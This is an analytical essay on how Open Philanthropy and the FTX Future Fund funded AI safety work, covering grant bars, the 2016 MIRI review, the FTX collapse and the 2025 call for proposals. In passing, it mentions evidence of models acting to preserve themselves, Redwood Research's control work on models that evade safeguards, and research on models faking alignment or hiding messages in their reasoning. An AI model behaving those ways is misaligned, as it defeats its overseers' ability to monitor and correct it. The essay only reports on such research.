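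A large funder's bar matters more than a small funder's because the applicants it rejects have few other places to go. Open Philanthropy gave far more to AI safety than anyone else and also supplied much of the Long-Term Future Fund's money. By August 2023, the fund and one Open Philanthropy team had been sharing information about applicants for about a year, according to a comment under a post by Linch (2023), a manager at the fund. In the post, *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Linch warned that well-coordinated grantmakers may be more likely to make the same mistakes. Sharing information can stop a dishonest applicant from moving on to the next funder, but it can also spread one funder's misjudgement to the others.

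### The 2016 review of MIRI

The best-documented case of Open Philanthropy applying a quality standard is its 2016 review of MIRI. At the time, MIRI spent about $2 million a year, mostly on a highly theoretical research programme called "agent foundations". A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an extra researcher would add. Four of the results were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to check. The fifth was about how a computer system could reason reliably about systems like itself.

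Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Dario Amodei), and two of them reviewed each of the four papers. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey, who handled the technical grants, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss what they had found.

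Overall, the reviewers thought the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one paper impressed its outside reviewer and another got very mixed reviews. Together, the results were about what the advisers would expect from an intelligent graduate student working unsupervised for one to three years. The advisers also strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI models, and that judgement looks right in hindsight.

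Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its research agenda and, with less confidence, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk. It thought there was a case for giving MIRI any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and gave $500,000 for one year, choosing the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". This was still the largest grant MIRI had received, according to MIRI (2016).

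Some of the reasons for giving MIRI anything had little to do with the papers. It had been writing about how to give AI the right values since 2001, when few others were, and it had drawn people into the field. The staff were also unsure of their own assessment. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

Open Philanthropy also worried about the field's reputation. It believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. This is the strong form of the quality defence, because it means a grantee could drive away people the field needed.

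MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. Later events partly support this. The outside academics never saw one of the five results, on "logical induction", because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. The following year, a widely admired machine-learning researcher reviewed this work very positively.

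Largely because of this review, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the amount it had refused. It was still sceptical overall because of its advisers' views, but it now saw a stronger case that the research might be extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like too strong an endorsement. Good Ventures lists a further grant to MIRI of $2,652,500 over two years.

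The review shows that Open Philanthropy took quality seriously, but it can't explain much of the low spending. Open Philanthropy held back $1 million a year for about a year, when Forbes put Moskovitz's wealth at $8 billion. Ten such refusals would have lowered annual giving by only $10 million. The review also took a great deal of the expert time that a high bar is supposed to protect. Open Philanthropy presumably learned a lot about the field from it, but it couldn't have reviewed dozens of groups so thoroughly.

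### The pause and the higher bar of 2023

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to work on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. Many projects were looking for money to replace FTX's, and a fall in the stock market, particularly in Meta's shares, had reduced the capital available. Open Philanthropy still made some urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear any new bar, and the pause ended around the turn of the year. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so the field's largest funder was making few new commitments just as public interest in AI began to grow quickly. The timing was unlucky, but a pause of less than two months explains little of the slow spending over several years.

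To set a new bar, Karnofsky and his team leads ranked nearly all the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, plus some by FTX's funders. For any two grants, they asked which they would make if they could make only one. They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, because a project's first $1 million may do much more good than its second. They then sorted the list into tiers and worked out how much money each possible cut-off would require.

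Staff would now fund anything at least as good as the grants in tier 4. They would fund tier 5 only under certain conditions, for example if a grant took little time to investigate. About 40% of the money from the previous 18 months had gone to grants in tier 4 or better, and about 70% to tier 5 or better. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% of the money would have met the new bar. One reader counted 142 of these grants in Open Philanthropy's database, worth about $235 million, which implies that roughly $106 million would have fallen below the bar. The percentages cover all longtermist causes, so the share for AI may have been quite different.

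The budget behind the bar was cautious. At a real return of 5%, a funder can spend about 8% of its initial capital each year for 20 years, or about 5.5% for 50 years. Spending was at about half the 20-year pace, so the new bar corresponded to about 4% a year. Karnofsky assumed that longtermist causes would receive 30% to 50% of all the money, so that 4% was only 1.2% to 2% of the total.

Karnofsky stressed that the other 45% of past grants weren't necessarily "bad". He had raised the bar because other funders had less money available and there was more work worth funding, and he expected longtermist giving to stay flat or rise. He was rationing money, which is no evidence that he thought the weaker grants did harm. One reader asked whether the marginal grant now had to be two or three times as good as before. Karnofsky had no good answer, because the ranking showed only which grants were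 better, not by how much.

The ranking also suggests that the bar wasn't especially high in the 18 months before 2023, at least by Open Philanthropy's later standard. Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants across all causes in 2022, more than in any earlier year, and found hundreds of longtermist grants to individuals and small projects through open calls. The quality defence therefore applies better to 2016 than to 2021 or 2022.

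New organisations may have faced a stricter standard than other applicants. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published such a standard, but Cotra said in 2023 that she was wary of inexperienced founders. Karnofsky's guidance on tier 5 also suggests a stricter standard, because he told staff to hesitate before making "implicit very long-term commitments". A new organisation usually needs such a commitment, whereas a grant for a student's research has a natural end.

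An unclear bar can also discourage founders from applying. Karnofsky couldn't describe the new bar in much detail because it depended on comparisons with particular grants, and outsiders hadn't seen how those were ranked. A reader connected with Charity Entrepreneurship, which starts new charities, said this made them more hesitant to start organisations that would need Open Philanthropy's longtermist money than ones that could apply to GiveWell, whose standards were clearer. Several heads of organisations offered to have their own tiers published. Others thought readers would mistake a judgement about one grant for a judgement about the whole organisation.

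### Betting on rare successes

Investors in new companies accept that most will fail, because one enormous success can pay for all the failures. If AI safety works the same way, a funder that tries hard to avoid bad grants may miss the few that matter most. Austin, who makes grants through the website Manifund, made this argument in the comments on Linch's post. Jeff Kaufman replied that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a philanthropist can do harm. For example, a grant might pay for public outreach by someone combative and unconvincing.

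Austin answered with two imaginary sets of 100 projects. The table shows the total value of each set if funders back every project, and if they use a filter that lets through half of the best projects and a tenth of the harmful ones. The filter is also an assumption, and the totals ignore what the projects cost.

| Value of the 100 projects | Fund them all | Use the filter |
|---|---|---|
| One at +1,000, four at −100, the rest about 0 | +600 | +460 |
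| Two at +1,000, three at −1,000, the rest about 0 | −1,000 | +700 |

A high bar is right if the worst projects do about as much harm as the best do good, but wrong if the harm is usually small. Austin thought the best projects did much more good than the worst did harm, and that the best often didn't look promising at first. His example was Manifold, a project he knew well, which the start-up investor Y Combinator had turned down. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* expresses more confidence that grantmakers can spot the top grants in advance. MATS gives Austin's view some support, since few people would have guessed from its first class of five fellows that it would become one of the field's main training programmes.

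*Turning risk appetite into impact* gives an older example. In the 1930s, Warren Weaver put almost all of his budget at the Rockefeller Foundation into a field he later named molecular biology, and he had little to show for it in the early years. By 1965 the field had produced 18 Nobel Prizes, 15 of them for people the foundation had funded, on average about two decades before they won. But Weaver was bold in choosing the field, and he may have been very selective about the scientists. A funder can follow his example by putting far more money into AI safety while keeping a high bar for each grant.

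Berger admitted that Open Philanthropy was disappointed with the technical grants that did clear its bar, which also weakens the quality defence. A bar that reliably picked out good research should have led to better results. The grants Open Philanthropy refused might have been even worse, but that would mean the field had little good research to protect.

### Judging new work by old results

A funder that bases its bar on past grants will be slow to notice when the work becomes more valuable. Berger admitted that this happened with technical safety research. He wrote that by early 2025, researchers had begun to find suggestive evidence of long-predicted dangers, such as models acting to preserve themselves.

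Karnofsky's early 2023 method was open to the same error. It compared new proposals with grants from roughly mid-2021 to the end of 2022, nearly all of which Open Philanthropy had made before ChatGPT was released. Staff could in principle account for how good they thought future opportunities would be when ranking grants, but Karnofsky doubted that differences in those opinions had affected the rankings much.

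This objection is weaker for the years before large language models, when past results were a better guide to what the next grant would achieve. In 2016 MIRI had just announced a second research agenda, based on machine learning, but had done too little work on it for Open Philanthropy to review.

### Whose reputation the bar protected

Oliver Habryka has argued that the bar partly protected the donors. According to the summary in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025), his main claim is that Moskovitz became more concerned about his own reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, a good project's risk of embarrassment had to be *obviously* low, not just low. Habryka thought this was because Open Philanthropy's staff didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to take part in the podcast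 where he said this, but sent a written response.

If Habryka's dates are right, this change can't explain slow spending before 2023. He has listed many people and groups who he thinks could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money for the work they thought most important. He acknowledges that Open Philanthropy funded almost all of them in 2022, directly or indirectly. In 2016 Open Philanthropy worried about appearing to endorse MIRI too strongly, but it published its doubts at length and made the grant anyway.

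Around the start of 2025, Muehlhauser replied to such criticism by writing that Open Philanthropy refused most of the proposals it saw and that most of the outside guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. The staff often thought a project was good but better suited to another funder, or they had other priorities that quarter. He said they had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with them in major ways, including some who doubted that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Because the staff were so uncertain about the risks, they had given most of the money to developing talent and to basic research rather than to advocacy for particular policies.

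He added that his colleagues advised more than 20 other donors, who had given tens of millions of dollars for work on catastrophic risks in the past year. Some of that money went to groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding. Habryka thought these donors made little difference, because Good Ventures still supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, and Berger's estimate that other donors supplied about 15% of the money in 2024 gives him some support. But Habryka excluded money that those donors would have given anyway, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

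Some refusals probably prevented harm, or would have if other funders had also refused. Linch described cases, with details disguised, in which the Long-Term Future Fund or another grantmaker had turned people down. In one, the staff couldn't tell how the proposed work differed from ordinary capabilities research. In others, they had serious concerns about an applicant's integrity, based for example on credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. But other donors later funded many of these projects. Linch also chose the examples partly because they involved possible harm, and said funders usually reject a project because they don't expect the results to justify the cost.

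Akash, who thought Open Philanthropy had wrongly held back people trying to explain AI risk to policymakers, also found it plausible that its gatekeeping had sometimes been "quite useful in preventing people from causing harm". But Akash probably disagreed with Open Philanthropy about how often it did so and how serious the harm would have been.

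## What faster spending bought

One funder, the FTX Future Fund, set out to give away large sums quickly in 2022, months before ChatGPT drew many newcomers to AI safety. Its record is the closest thing to a test of whether Open Philanthropy could have found good uses for more money.

### The Future Fund's methods and grants

The FTX Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022 with a team of four. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle give away $1 billion, according to its *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022). Its chief executive, Beckstead, had managed Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants until 2021.

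By mid-June the fund had already passed $100 million. In an update on its first months, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI received 76 of them, worth about $20 million. The table shows how the fund found them. (The AI amounts add up to $21 million because of rounding.)

| Method | All grants | Total | AI grants | Total for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
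| Open call for applications | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Part-time outside grantmakers | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Chosen by the fund's staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |

The open call lasted three weeks and drew over 1,700 applications. Staff decided on all but roughly 12% of them within about two weeks. They funded 4%. Most applications had little to do with the fund's goals, and those that fitted its priorities did much better, so the low acceptance rate doesn't show that the bar was especially high. By comparison, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37% of its applications between January 2022 and April 2023, with a median reply time of 29 days.

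The staff had hoped that the call would attract founders from outside the field, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read about existential risk, but few applied. Most of the interesting applications came from people already working on these problems or involved in the effective altruism movement. One exception in AI was Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, who received $1.5 million for himself, his students and his collaborators to work on the theory of alignment.

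This is some of the best evidence for the view that there was too little to fund. A funder with plenty of money advertised widely in early 2022 and found about $5 million worth of AI projects it wanted to support. But the call was open for only three weeks, and one reader doubted that people with full-time jobs and no ties to the movement could form a good plan that quickly. Another followed Sam Bankman-Fried on Twitter and still didn't hear of the fund until mid-April, after the call had closed. Staff at three University of California campuses were asking for details such as the foundation's address or tax status so that they could process applications. The call is therefore much better evidence of who was ready to apply at once than of who would have applied with a year's notice.

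The FTX Future Fund had more success when it let other people choose grants. It gave over 100 part-time grantmakers budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) explained that large funders don't always know about the best opportunities. The fund's staff screened the proposed grants mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved them within 72 hours.

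Staff thought that they wouldn't otherwise have known about most of these grants, and that the grants were about as good as the fund's others. This supports the critics, because it suggests that a small central team would have missed worthwhile projects in 2022. Each dollar granted also took less than half as much staff time as in the open call, not counting the outside grantmakers' time.

The supply was still limited. More than half of the outside grantmakers had made no grants by mid-June, even though the fund based their pay partly on how much they gave. A single $5 million grant to Ought was almost certainly counted under AI, and if so, it made up nearly half of the $11 million. Ought was not a new discovery, since Open Philanthropy also funded it.

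Excluding the Ought grant and the staff's one AI grant, the remaining 74 grants totaled roughly $10 million. Some of this paid for training. The fund gave up to $490,000 for a nine-week course for as many as 100 students, and made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students' summer research, mostly in AI safety. Ord thought these kinds of grants were worth making early.

In under four months, the fund committed nearly as much to AI as Open Philanthropy gave to technical safety in all of 2022, which Cotra estimated at $25 million. The two figures cover slightly different kinds of work, but a second funder evidently could place a lot more money that year.

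Whether the fund spent its money well is harder to judge, because its staff were assessing their own work after less than four months. They thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the outside grants, by value, even without deferring to the people who proposed them. They had seen few grants that looked harmful, but thought it was too early to tell whether the new projects would succeed. They planned a more systematic review after the trial ended in October, and FTX collapsed in November.

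### The collapse and the rescue

The FTX Future Fund team resigned on 10 November 2022. They were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*).

Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had not received all their money, and also accepted them from people who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors and customers. It did not promise to replace every grant, and said it would consider these applicants alongside other opportunities. As part of the rescue, it spent $753,162 on career changes for individuals who had lost funding.

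Cotra had worked at Open Philanthropy for six years without leading a grant. She told 80,000 Hours that she then made about 50 in roughly six weeks, when hundreds of people had lost promised money or feared having to return it. Other work had to wait. Posting as Ajeya, she recalled being sent a list of academics whom Open Philanthropy might ask for proposals in November and December. She was interested but had no time, and later thought she should have contacted at least a few of them.

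People who had already received their grants risked having to repay them, because FTX's bankruptcy estate was collecting money for creditors and wanted some of the donations back. *FTX Examiner Report*, Molly's post about a court-appointed examiner's findings, says that the estate had a list of over 1,200 charitable donations and recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits of all kinds without going to court. Some people with grants under $50,000 also received letters demanding repayment.

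In October 2023, FTX asked the court for a subpoena to get information from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had received at least $6.5 million from FTX, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The deadline for filing claims against grantees was November 2024, and the estate apparently did not extend it, according to Molly's *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Some grantees therefore spent two years unsure whether they could keep their money.

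A slower fund with the same donor would also have broken its promises and received demands for repayment. Spending quickly did widen the damage, because more people had come to depend on the money by November. But the main danger was relying on one donor whose wealth turned out to be fraudulent, and vetting grantees carefully does not reduce that danger. Good Ventures' money came mainly from shares in real companies. Its comparable risk was a fall in share prices, which might force it to cut grants but would not lead a bankruptcy court to reclaim old ones.

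The rescue is better evidence about speed than the collapse. Open Philanthropy had gone over a year without a properly functioning technical safety programme, yet in the emergency Cotra, who was new to the job, approved dozens of grants in weeks. She disliked deciding so quickly because she couldn't look into anything in depth. But she thought most technical grants from 2015 to 2022 had also depended on rules of thumb, such as whether the applicant was an impressive researcher who cared about AI safety.

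Cotra wasn't on the technical team in those years, and the long review of MIRI in 2016 shows that some decisions involved far more work. If she is right about the rest, Open Philanthropy scrutinized grants less than defenders of a high bar suppose, despite its slow pace, and could have made more grants of the same kind without lowering its standard of review.

She later tried a much more careful approach. From late 2023 to mid-2024 she ran a narrow call for tests of how well AI agents perform realistic tasks, and awarded $25 million. Applicants had to explain in detail why their tests would be informative. She acknowledged that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much across ten areas with far less effort. By early 2025, according to Berger, the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the tests. That is a quick and visible result, but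 nobody knows what $50 million spread across ten areas would have achieved.

### Early grants with visible results

Early grants are another way to judge what extra money might have done. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley grew to about 25 technical researchers within six years of its $5.5 million founding grant. The count of researchers comes from outside the funder, but it measures the centre's size, not the value of its research.

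The training programme MATS is the most striking success for its price. Berger reports that one of its recent graduates won a best paper award at a leading AI conference, which is a judgement from outside MATS. The high share of former students working in AI safety is MATS's own figure, and it includes people at AI companies. The $250,000 grant of 2019 kept a small project going long enough to earn larger grants, which is about the most a seed grant can do, but it didn't pay for everything MATS has done since.

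In Open Philanthropy's 2023 recruitment post, Cotra recalled that Karnofsky personally handled the funding of Redwood Research. Coefficient Giving credits Redwood with pioneering ways to keep AI models under control even if they try to get around their safeguards, and considers this one of the most promising kinds of safety research. It says the UK AI Security Institute now works on this too. The funder is praising its own choice, but a government institute's decision to take up the work is some independent support.

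Epoch AI has the best outside reviews. It collects data on computing power and progress in AI, and the British government and many newspapers have cited it. The prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has praised its work, and the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose gave it an award in 2024. But Epoch AI only began in 2022, so its success is weak evidence of what a funder could have supported in 2017.

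FTX gave the Center for AI Safety at least $6.5 million in 2022, more than the Berkeley centre's founding grant. The Center for AI Safety survived FTX's collapse, and by 2025 it was running a competition that Open Philanthropy recommended to researchers as another source of money. A large, fast gift can therefore support an organisation that outlasts its donor, though the organisation's survival doesn't show how much safer it has made AI.

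Funders choose which successes to report. Coefficient Giving's examples come from its 2025 appeal to other donors, which doesn't give their costs or the number of similar grants that failed. The appeal covers ten years of giving, but its examples leave out the Berkeley centre, OpenAI and MIRI, three of the best-known grantees of 2016 and 2017. All the technical research it describes seems to date from 2021 or later.

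That pattern fits Berger's admission that the results of past technical grants had been disappointing. It also suggests that early funding worked best when it was spent on training people, although a handful of examples picked by the funder can't prove this.

### The 2025 call for proposals

In 2025, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million in technical safety funding and said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. It called the offer "partly an experiment" to learn how much demand there was for such funding. Researchers could start with a 300-word summary and expect a reply within two weeks. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million, and Open Philanthropy aimed to decide on each within about two months. It warned that new organisations would face a higher bar than other applicants.

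Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published how many people applied, how good the proposals were or how much it granted in the end, but the growth in its giving is indirect evidence. By Coefficient Giving's figures, its wider AI safety commitments rose in 2025 by just under five times the $40 million planned for the call for proposals. Either the call grew well beyond its plan or most of the new money reached grantees by other routes. Either way, the staff found much more that they wanted to fund, though that doesn't show that the work was good.

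A later call by the UK AI Security Institute gives some idea of the demand. The institute received more than 800 applications for alignment research from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and chose 60, or at most 7.5% of applications. As at the Future Fund, most applicants were rejected early. But this call covered only alignment, and it drew more applications than the highest estimate of the number of technical safety researchers in 2022 (558). Many of the applicants were probably not working in the field three years earlier.

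### Would the same people have applied earlier?

Open Philanthropy noted in its 2025 call that many researchers had switched to AI safety in the previous few years and done useful work. Most of them were presumably already doing research of some kind in 2019. The important question is whether money alone would have persuaded them to switch before language models became so capable.

The timing of the funding shortage suggests that faster spending before 2023 would not have helped many of the projects that later sought money. In July 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that grantmakers had complained for years of having too few people and projects to fund, but that money had become the main shortage in the past month or two. Ville and Jona quoted him in their review of the funding landscape and added that two small funds had received about 600 and 500 applications that year.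 They also reported that Open Philanthropy believed a lack of opportunities had mostly limited its spending on catastrophic risks, and that these fields could now absorb more money.

Wentworth was relying largely on what he had heard from others, though. FTX's money had also vanished a few months earlier, so some of the people competing for grants in 2023 would have been supported by the Future Fund in 2022. The change he described was partly a loss of donors, and good applicants appeared less suddenly than his account suggests.

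The research topics in the 2025 call are better evidence. Of the 21 areas Open Philanthropy listed, 14 are explicitly about language models or belong to a group that is. They include testing whether a model pretends to share its developers' goals during training, and whether it hides messages in its written reasoning. Language models existed in 2019, but they were too weak for most of these experiments. Christiano found that even GPT-3, released in 2020, was too weak for much of the research he had hoped to do.

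Researchers could have studied most of the other seven areas earlier, including what a neural network represents internally and why models behave well or badly in new situations. Levine's grant shows that a mathematician whose work didn't need a powerful model would accept funding for it before ChatGPT. A call for proposals in 2019 might have found a few more like him. But two of the seven areas, conceptual work on AI risk and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, were among the three for which Open Philanthropy set a higher bar in 2025. By its own later judgement, some of the work it could have funded in 2019 was not what the field most needed.

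The case for earlier spending is stronger if the aim was to train people. Someone who started studying image-recognition models in 2019 could have moved to language models in 2022 with three years' experience. Coefficient Giving says newcomers to AI safety often struggle to find a mentor. People who started in 2019 could have been mentoring them by 2025.
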